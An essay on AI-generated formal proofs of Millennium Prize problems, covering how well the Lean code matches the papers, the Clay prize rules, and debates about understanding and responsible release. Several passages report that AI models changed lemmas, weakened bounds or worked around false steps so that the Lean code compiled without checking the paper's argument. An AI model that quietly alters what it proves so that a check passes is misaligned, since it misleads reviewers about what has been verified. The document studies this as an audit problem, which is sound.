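The loop stops as soon as Lean accepts any proof of X, whether or not it resembles the paper's proof. If the written proof contains a real error, a faithful translation will never compile, so the loop can finish only by departing from the paper. A successful run therefore shows that X is true, but not that the paper's proof is correct.

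Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof of the Navier–Stokes theorem still needs ordinary peer review. They accept that OpenAI's Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

### Four derivatives or five

They then compare OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and describe two mismatches in detail. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which solves the equation Nφ = F. Here F is a given smooth function of two periodic variables with average 0, and N is the derivative in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). The lemma bounds the derivatives of the solution φ up to order m in terms of the derivatives of F, up to order m + 4 in the paper and m + 5 in the Lean code.

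Both numbers come from the same kind of calculation. One can write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), where |k| measures how fine the wave is. Three facts then give the bound:

- If F has j bounded derivatives, the height of wave k is at most a multiple of $(1+|k|)^{-j}$.
- Solving the equation divides wave k by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, which can be very small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.029, so the division makes that wave 34 times larger before the constant factor. In general the division costs one power of |k|.
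- Taking m derivatives of the solution costs another m powers.

With m + 4 derivatives of F, the remaining power is −(m + 4) + 1 + m = −3. For the argument to work, the contributions of all the waves must have a finite sum:

| Derivatives of F | Size of wave k in the bound | Sum over all waves |
|---|---|---|
| m + 3 | $(1+\lvert k\rvert)^{-2}$ | Infinite |
| m + 4 (paper) | $(1+\lvert k\rvert)^{-3}$ | Finite |
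| m + 5 (Lean) | $(1+\lvert k\rvert)^{-4}$ | Finite |

The paper uses the smallest number of derivatives for which this argument works. The Lean code uses one more, so its version of the lemma is weaker. Several related estimates in the code have the same extra derivative.

The difference seems harmless. F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, and OpenAI's Lean proof reaches the main theorem with the weaker bound. The calculation also supports the paper's stronger bound, but Lean has not checked that bound in these estimates.

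The second mismatch is in the paper's proof that two solutions with the same starting flow and force must agree. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two flows. The Lean bound also involves how quickly that difference varies in space, so the two bounds are not interchangeable. The paper also cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The model's Lean proof reaches the same conclusion with an easier special case instead, presumably because it was simpler to formalise.

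Mickus and Petkevičius cite this work as a warning about translation, but by their rules neither mismatch seems to matter for the main theorem. As with the Riemann hypothesis, people need to check the final statement, its definitions and any unproved steps, but not lemmas that have complete proofs. Readers can therefore ignore the extra derivative if they only want to know whether statements (C) and (D) are true, but not if they plan to use Lemma 8.6 in another paper.

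Bastounis and colleagues say that using AI to translate a written proof into Lean and then compiling the result "may offer no confidence" in the original argument. That is true of the cubic example, where the written argument failed completely, but too pessimistic about Lemma 8.6, because a machine-checked bound with one extra derivative is good evidence that the lemma is at least roughly right. How much confidence the code gives depends on how closely it follows the paper, and readers can find that out only by comparing the two.

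They also expect to find substantial mismatches in OpenAI's paper on the Euler equations, but their examination of it is only preliminary.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation into Lean is even harder.

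Their example is an imaginary textbook in which p is a particular polynomial and n₀ is the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The textbook then defines r = 1/(n₀ + 1) and includes the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

If p is x₁² + x₂² − n, then n₀ = 3 and r = 1/4, because 0, 1 and 2 are sums of two squares and 3 is not. But if p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation p = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so n₀ does not exist and r is undefined.

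A careless translation can hide this. Lean's `sInf` function returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that defines n₀ with this function gives n₀ = 0 and r = 1 in the second case, and Lean accepts the identity. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation because the original sentence refers to a number that doesn't exist, and they think a trustworthy translator would have to refuse to translate it.

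To know when to refuse, the translator must decide whether n₀ exists, which is the statement

- ∃ n, ∀ x₁, …, x_k, p(n, x₁, …, x_k) ≠ 0

The paper proves that when k is at least 9, no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial p with k unknowns and a parameter n, whether the equation p = 0 has a solution for all n. This holds even if the algorithm can use an oracle that solves the halting problem. The proof uses the fact that for any program, there is a polynomial with nine unknowns whose equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. Some n therefore has no solution exactly when the program runs forever on some input. The oracle can check each input separately, but there are infinitely many inputs.

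Each additional alternation of quantifiers makes the problem harder. This is the basis for the slogan that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". The slogan is broader than the theorem, because in the appendix "any" means only any problem solvable by taking some fixed, finite number of limits.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only to a translator that gives a definite answer for every polynomial. It doesn't cover one that sometimes asks the author for help, as Browning and colleagues did.

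A translator could also avoid the decision by adding "n₀ exists" as an explicit hypothesis of the Lean theorem. The theorem would then be conditional, which is not quite what the textbook says, but readers could see from its statement what is missing. A real textbook would normally prove that n₀ exists before using it, and the translator would only have to translate that proof.

The theorem rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but it doesn't show how often translators make mistakes on actual papers. Similarly, no algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, yet programmers often prove that a particular program stops. The failures in Meta's textbooks and in the multiplication campaign were ordinary mistakes that people found by reading.

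Bastounis and colleagues found their own examples with some help from GPT-6 Astra. They told it which lemma worried them, and it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. Confirming the mismatches by hand took much longer.

### Matching a paper to its code

Some projects now publish the comparison along with the code. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss (2026)*, a paper written largely by AI agents, comes with a guide that lists the Lean declarations for each numbered statement and proof step. The guide also covers differences in form, such as explicit constants in the code where the paper gives only orders of magnitude. Most of the results the paper cites are hypotheses in the Lean code, so the conclusions that use them are conditional. The paper is good evidence that a detailed match is possible, at least when the same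 workflow produces the paper and the code.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that helps authors check whether Lean theorems match the statements in their paper, without reading any Lean proofs. It shows each hypothesis of a Lean theorem beside the assumption in the paper that it represents, and marks any hypothesis that the paper doesn't mention. The team tried the tool on its own work. In a paper on neural causal models, it proved 20 of the 29 results and refuted two minor ones that no small change could fix.

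Refutations like those are easily missed when only the main theorem is fixed, because a model that can freely change the lemmas will usually work around a false one. If people fix the Lean statement of every lemma before the model starts, the model has to prove each one as written or report that it can't. Had this been done, the number of derivatives in Lemma 8.6 could not have changed unnoticed. The model could still prove each lemma by a different argument, so this would check the paper's statements but not its reasoning.

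A formal statement sometimes needs a hypothesis that the paper omits, as happened with the journal papers. The audit instructions for *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a project on a theorem from quantum computing, therefore distinguish hypotheses that are mathematically necessary from those that weaken the theorem. The auditor also has to search the code for names such as "bridge", "residual" and "package", which may indicate that an unproved step has become an assumption.

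Doing all this by hand is slow. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanTrail, a program that automates part of it. For each definition or theorem in a paper, LeanTrail finds up to about 20 possible counterparts in the code, and a language model judges whether any of them means the same thing. A separate program checks whether the proof is complete. The model isn't given that result, so it can't mistake an unfinished proof for a finished one.

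LeanTrail was tested on 98 items from three projects, which two people had already classified. One mismatch between a paper and its Lean code involved a constant that was meant to be the same in every case, but that the Lean statement allowed to vary. LeanTrail classified about 92% of the items correctly with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-6 Sol, but the two models made different mistakes. Of the items that Gemini 3.8 Flash classified as fully formalised, 18% were not. GPT-6 Sol made no errors of this kind, but it recognised only about half of the fully formalised items.

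The test included only seven such items, so these percentages could easily change with more data. The more cautious model is safer for an audit because its mistakes lead to some unnecessary checking by a person, whereas the other model's mistakes could leave a weakened theorem unnoticed. Venturim and colleagues still recommend that a person confirm every item that LeanTrail reports as formalised.

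## Who decides that a problem is solved

When people disagree about whether a famous problem is "solved", one may mean that the theorem is true, another that mathematicians accept and understand the proof, and another that somebody is due a prize. A Lean check can settle whether the theorem is true, if the formal statement is right. Acceptance and understanding build up slowly, through papers, seminars and attempts to reuse the ideas, and nobody is in charge of them. Only the Clay Mathematics Institute can award a Millennium Prize.

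MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists each problem's mathematical status separately from its status at the Clay Mathematics Institute. In late November 2026, it listed both the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem as "active" at Clay. It listed the Riemann hypothesis as mathematically "solved" but called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result only a "proposed solution", although Lean has checked both proofs. MathWorld doesn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that the Lean community had publicly certified the Riemann proof.

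### The prize rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), whose text dates from 2018, sets four conditions for a prize:

- A "qualifying outlet" has published the solution.
- At least two years have passed since then.
- The solution has achieved general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide.
- It satisfactorily answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

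A qualifying outlet is normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute, with a named editorial board and a published process for sending papers to experts. A GitHub repository or an archive of Lean files doesn't meet that description. Clay can relax the requirements if experts tell it that a published solution is probably correct, but the two-year wait still applies. For example, if a journal published OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper in January 2027, Clay could not consider it before January 2029. If Clay then thought the paper merited detailed consideration, a committee of at least three people would examine it.

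The rules don't mention formal proof. To judge acceptance, Clay may consider articles and books by independent researchers, conferences, awards and anything else that indicates a consensus. A Lean certificate could fall into that last category, but it can't replace publication or shorten the wait.

Clay treats a proof and a disproof equally for the Navier–Stokes and P versus NP problems, so OpenAI's breakdown theorem is as eligible for the prize as a proof of smoothness would have been. For the other problems, Clay has to judge whether a counterexample effectively resolves the problem. If it does, it can earn the full prize. But a counterexample to the Hodge conjecture, for example, might depend on one unusual kind of shape and leave the conjecture plausible for all the others. Its discoverer could then receive a small award from other funds, and the million-dollar prize would remain on offer.

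Clay's rule about small awards doesn't cover Navier–Stokes, which matters because OpenAI's theorem uses an outside force. If the rule did apply, Clay could treat the forced case as a special one and keep the prize for a theorem without a force. Scientific American wrote that OpenAI had solved the problem as written, but not as many experts imagine it, which left Clay in a quandary. Clay alone decides whether an answer is satisfactory, but it would have trouble defending a refusal because OpenAI proved exactly what two of the four official statements require.

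Clay must also consider whether a solution depends crucially on ideas that others had already published. It can mention that earlier work in the citation or include its authors in the award. theHigherGeometer imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa under this rule, reasoning that Clay can't give the prize to an AI. This is speculation. The rule is about adding earlier authors to an award, so it may not allow Clay to honour them alone.

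OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. This may make little formal difference, because Clay doesn't accept submissions for the Millennium Prizes and expects to notice any plausible solution itself. It could still make an award, which the winner could refuse. The money was probably not the motive, since Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) gives an estimate of at least $10 million for the cost of computing and electricity. theHigherGeometer was unimpressed by OpenAI's decision and contrasted the company's behaviour with that of senior mathematicians, who tend to leave a problem alone when they hear that a colleague's student is working on it.

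### The precedent of Perelman

Clay has awarded only one Millennium Prize. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and Clay announced the award in 2010. According to Communications of the ACM, the proof was extremely sketchy even to experts, and Clay funded other mathematicians to work through it and explain it in detail. Two pairs of mathematicians published full accounts in 2007, and the two-year wait began only then. Perelman declined the money, objecting that Clay had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own.

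This precedent is encouraging for proofs that first appear in an unreadable form. Clay began the waiting period for Perelman's proof when other people published their explanations of it, so a good account of the Riemann proof by someone other than Levent Alpöge might also begin one. This isn't certain, because Clay has since replaced the rules it used for Perelman. Perelman also clearly understood his own proof, whereas Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of his. The people writing the explanation can ask Claude, but no human author can answer all their questions.

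### Acceptance without understanding

In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) cautiously described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the news a milestone but was also cautious, saying only that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

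By December 4, Clay was less cautious about correctness. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance", but predicts that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. Clay concedes that formal verification was far less developed when it wrote the rules, but maintains that their principles, which concern correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, remain valid.

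The word "required" is striking because the rules never mention understanding. Under the rules, a proof must be generally accepted, and mathematicians could accept a proof that none of them understands. According to Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine expected this to happen with the Riemann proof if the Lean code passed its checks, which it did. Clay's statement suggests that this kind of acceptance won't be enough for a prize, and Clay decides how its rules are interpreted.

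### What a certificate leaves out

Lean's strongest supporters don't claim that it provides understanding. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. But Aaronson also thought that 17 million lines of Lean would not satisfy mathematicians, and that distilling the ideas would take years. The Lean community certified the proof as formally correct and left the explanation of its new mathematics for later.

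De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, go further and deny that OpenAI has really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They call a proof logical if a machine can check it without understanding it, and intelligible if it gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use again. They think a real solution has to be both. Until recently, proofs usually were both, because no person could construct an enormous logical proof without understanding its main ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede compare OpenAI's "yes" to the answer 42 in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, although they accept that the Lean proof is a genuine and important contribution.

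They are just as critical of ideas without proofs. Their example is William Thurston's geometrization theorem for a class of three-dimensional spaces, a major insight that came with incomplete proofs. The mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn warned in 1993 that such work could become a roadblock for the field.

Whether to reserve the word "solution" for an intelligible proof is partly a matter of taste. De Toffoli and Duede can point to Clay's own page on the Navier–Stokes problem, which lists understanding as one reason for wanting a proof. But a theorem can be useful long before people understand why it is true. Number theorists can already use everything they had proved on the assumption of the Riemann hypothesis without reading any of the Lean code, though adapting the method to a new problem is much harder.

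Terence Tao treats understanding as a matter of degree. He ordered the three announcements of November 20 by how well "digested" they were:

| Result | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Unforced Euler blow-up | Readable | Complete |
| Unforced Navier–Stokes blow-up | Readable but incomplete | Missing the numerical certificate |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | None | Complete |

The Riemann hypothesis comes last in Tao's order, yet it is far more certain than the Navier–Stokes result above it. We therefore can't judge how likely a proof is to be correct from how well people understand it.

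### Whether an early answer spoils a problem

On September 3, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao raised a different worry, that a mostly AI-generated solution of the Navier–Stokes problem would spoil it as a source of new ideas. He didn't expect a solution to transform weather forecasting, because people who simulate fluids already know from experience how well their methods work. For mathematicians, much of the problem's value lay in the further advances it could inspire. Tao had hoped that AI would help people solve the problem and prepare the next round of work.

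One reply is that people can explain a proof after a machine has found it, as they did with Perelman's proof, which left out many details. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu provided some evidence for this when they released their readable proof of unforced Euler blow-up after OpenAI's agents had settled the question. But they had been working on related problems for months, so their persistence doesn't show that newcomers will take up a problem once it has an answer.

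A later explanation doesn't fully answer Tao's worry either. A good account of OpenAI's shrinking vortex would teach mathematicians the ideas in that proof, but not the ideas they might have found by another route. Nobody can measure that loss, but it will probably be larger if universities continue to reward the first proof of a theorem much more than a good explanation of it.

In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematical videos for the public, argues that proofs earned credit partly because they were a sign of understanding, and that they are a poorer sign when a machine can produce them without it. He wants mathematicians to give similar credit for what he calls a motivated explanation, which answers the question "how would you think of that?"

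A proof can begin with a strange definition that only the later steps justify. A motivated explanation introduces each new idea only after showing the problem it addresses, and it can start with a mistake. An explanation of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, might first show that the obvious choice of force becomes infinite, then introduce the pulses that prevent this.

Sanderson admits that judging such work is more subjective than checking a proof, and that no program like Lean will ever be able to do it. He also acknowledges that his proposal favours the kind of work he does himself. But the problem he describes is older than AI. Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large collection of expert introductions, and has said that his Fields Medal made him feel freer to do it. Mathematicians without that recognition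 may feel less free to take on such work.

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry reached a similar conclusion at a summit in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends changing academic incentives as the value of different kinds of work shifts. It also recommends using formal proof to supplement existing mathematical practice and having subject experts guide the construction of reusable libraries.

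Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds the tone of his colleagues' responses to these developments generally positive and encouraging, even though they all expect their daily work to change. This surprised the people he met at a gathering of science and technology startups.

### Releasing hundreds of results at once

OpenAI's October release raised these issues on a much larger scale. In *This is normal bad work*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) writes that a mathematician who proves a theorem has to say which steps are new and which are known, and should improve on earlier explanations where those were poor. She argues that OpenAI neglected these duties, splitting 372 results over hundreds of badly written papers without proper attribution. In her view, a referee would reject them all. She adds that some ChatGPT users had already found some of the same results and were writing them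 up properly when OpenAI published.

Her criticism of the exposition seems fair, and OpenAI itself promised to improve its citations and presentation. She is less convincing when she calls the release normal progress that experts would soon have matched. That may be true of many results, but it is hard to believe of the proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8.

In September, before the release, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about creating an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. Its nine members include Gowers, Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten. They take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that the members have agreed to confidentiality but to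 no other limits on what they can say in public.

The group received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians and published its advice on September 29. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. If a company does it anyway and a mathematician fully understands the resulting paper, that person should follow the usual routine of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. Most of the other recommendations concern proofs that nobody yet understands. OpenAI published its results a week later, and OpenAI says that it drew on the advice:

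| AGMAI's advice | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued, but said it was working to release the model |
| Publish in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Cite related work and write conventional, readable papers | Promised improvements in future releases |
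| Give the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Gave prompts and summaries for ten proofs, and an average for computing |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state what is unfinished | Released Lean code for many proofs and promised more |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Disclosed the number of problems attempted |
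| Fund work on human understanding without directing it | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI did worst on readability. AGMAI had asked companies to search the literature and improve the writing before release instead of leaving that work to mathematicians, since a language model can do much of it.

AGMAI also wants existing nonprofit institutions to choose which efforts to understand the results get funded. OpenAI promised to fund such efforts but didn't say who would choose them. Capucci (2026) liked the group's advice and highlighted its remarks on access, which he took to mean that AI companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models.

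OpenAI has since tried another way of getting a result explained. In October it announced an AI-generated construction of a quantum Yang–Mills theory, the type of theory physicists use to describe forces between elementary particles. MathWorld reports that the company named a group led by David Gross to examine and explain the work. In November the group reported that the construction satisfies the Wightman axioms, a standard list of requirements for a quantum field theory. AGMAI says the mathematical community should lead the development of understanding, so it matters how independently of OpenAI this group can work.

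The construction addresses only part of another Millennium problem, Yang–Mills existence and mass gap. A full solution must also prove that the theory has a positive mass gap, meaning roughly that every particle in it has at least some fixed positive mass, and this is still open. Clay considers only complete solutions, so the construction could not win the prize even if every mathematician understood and accepted it.
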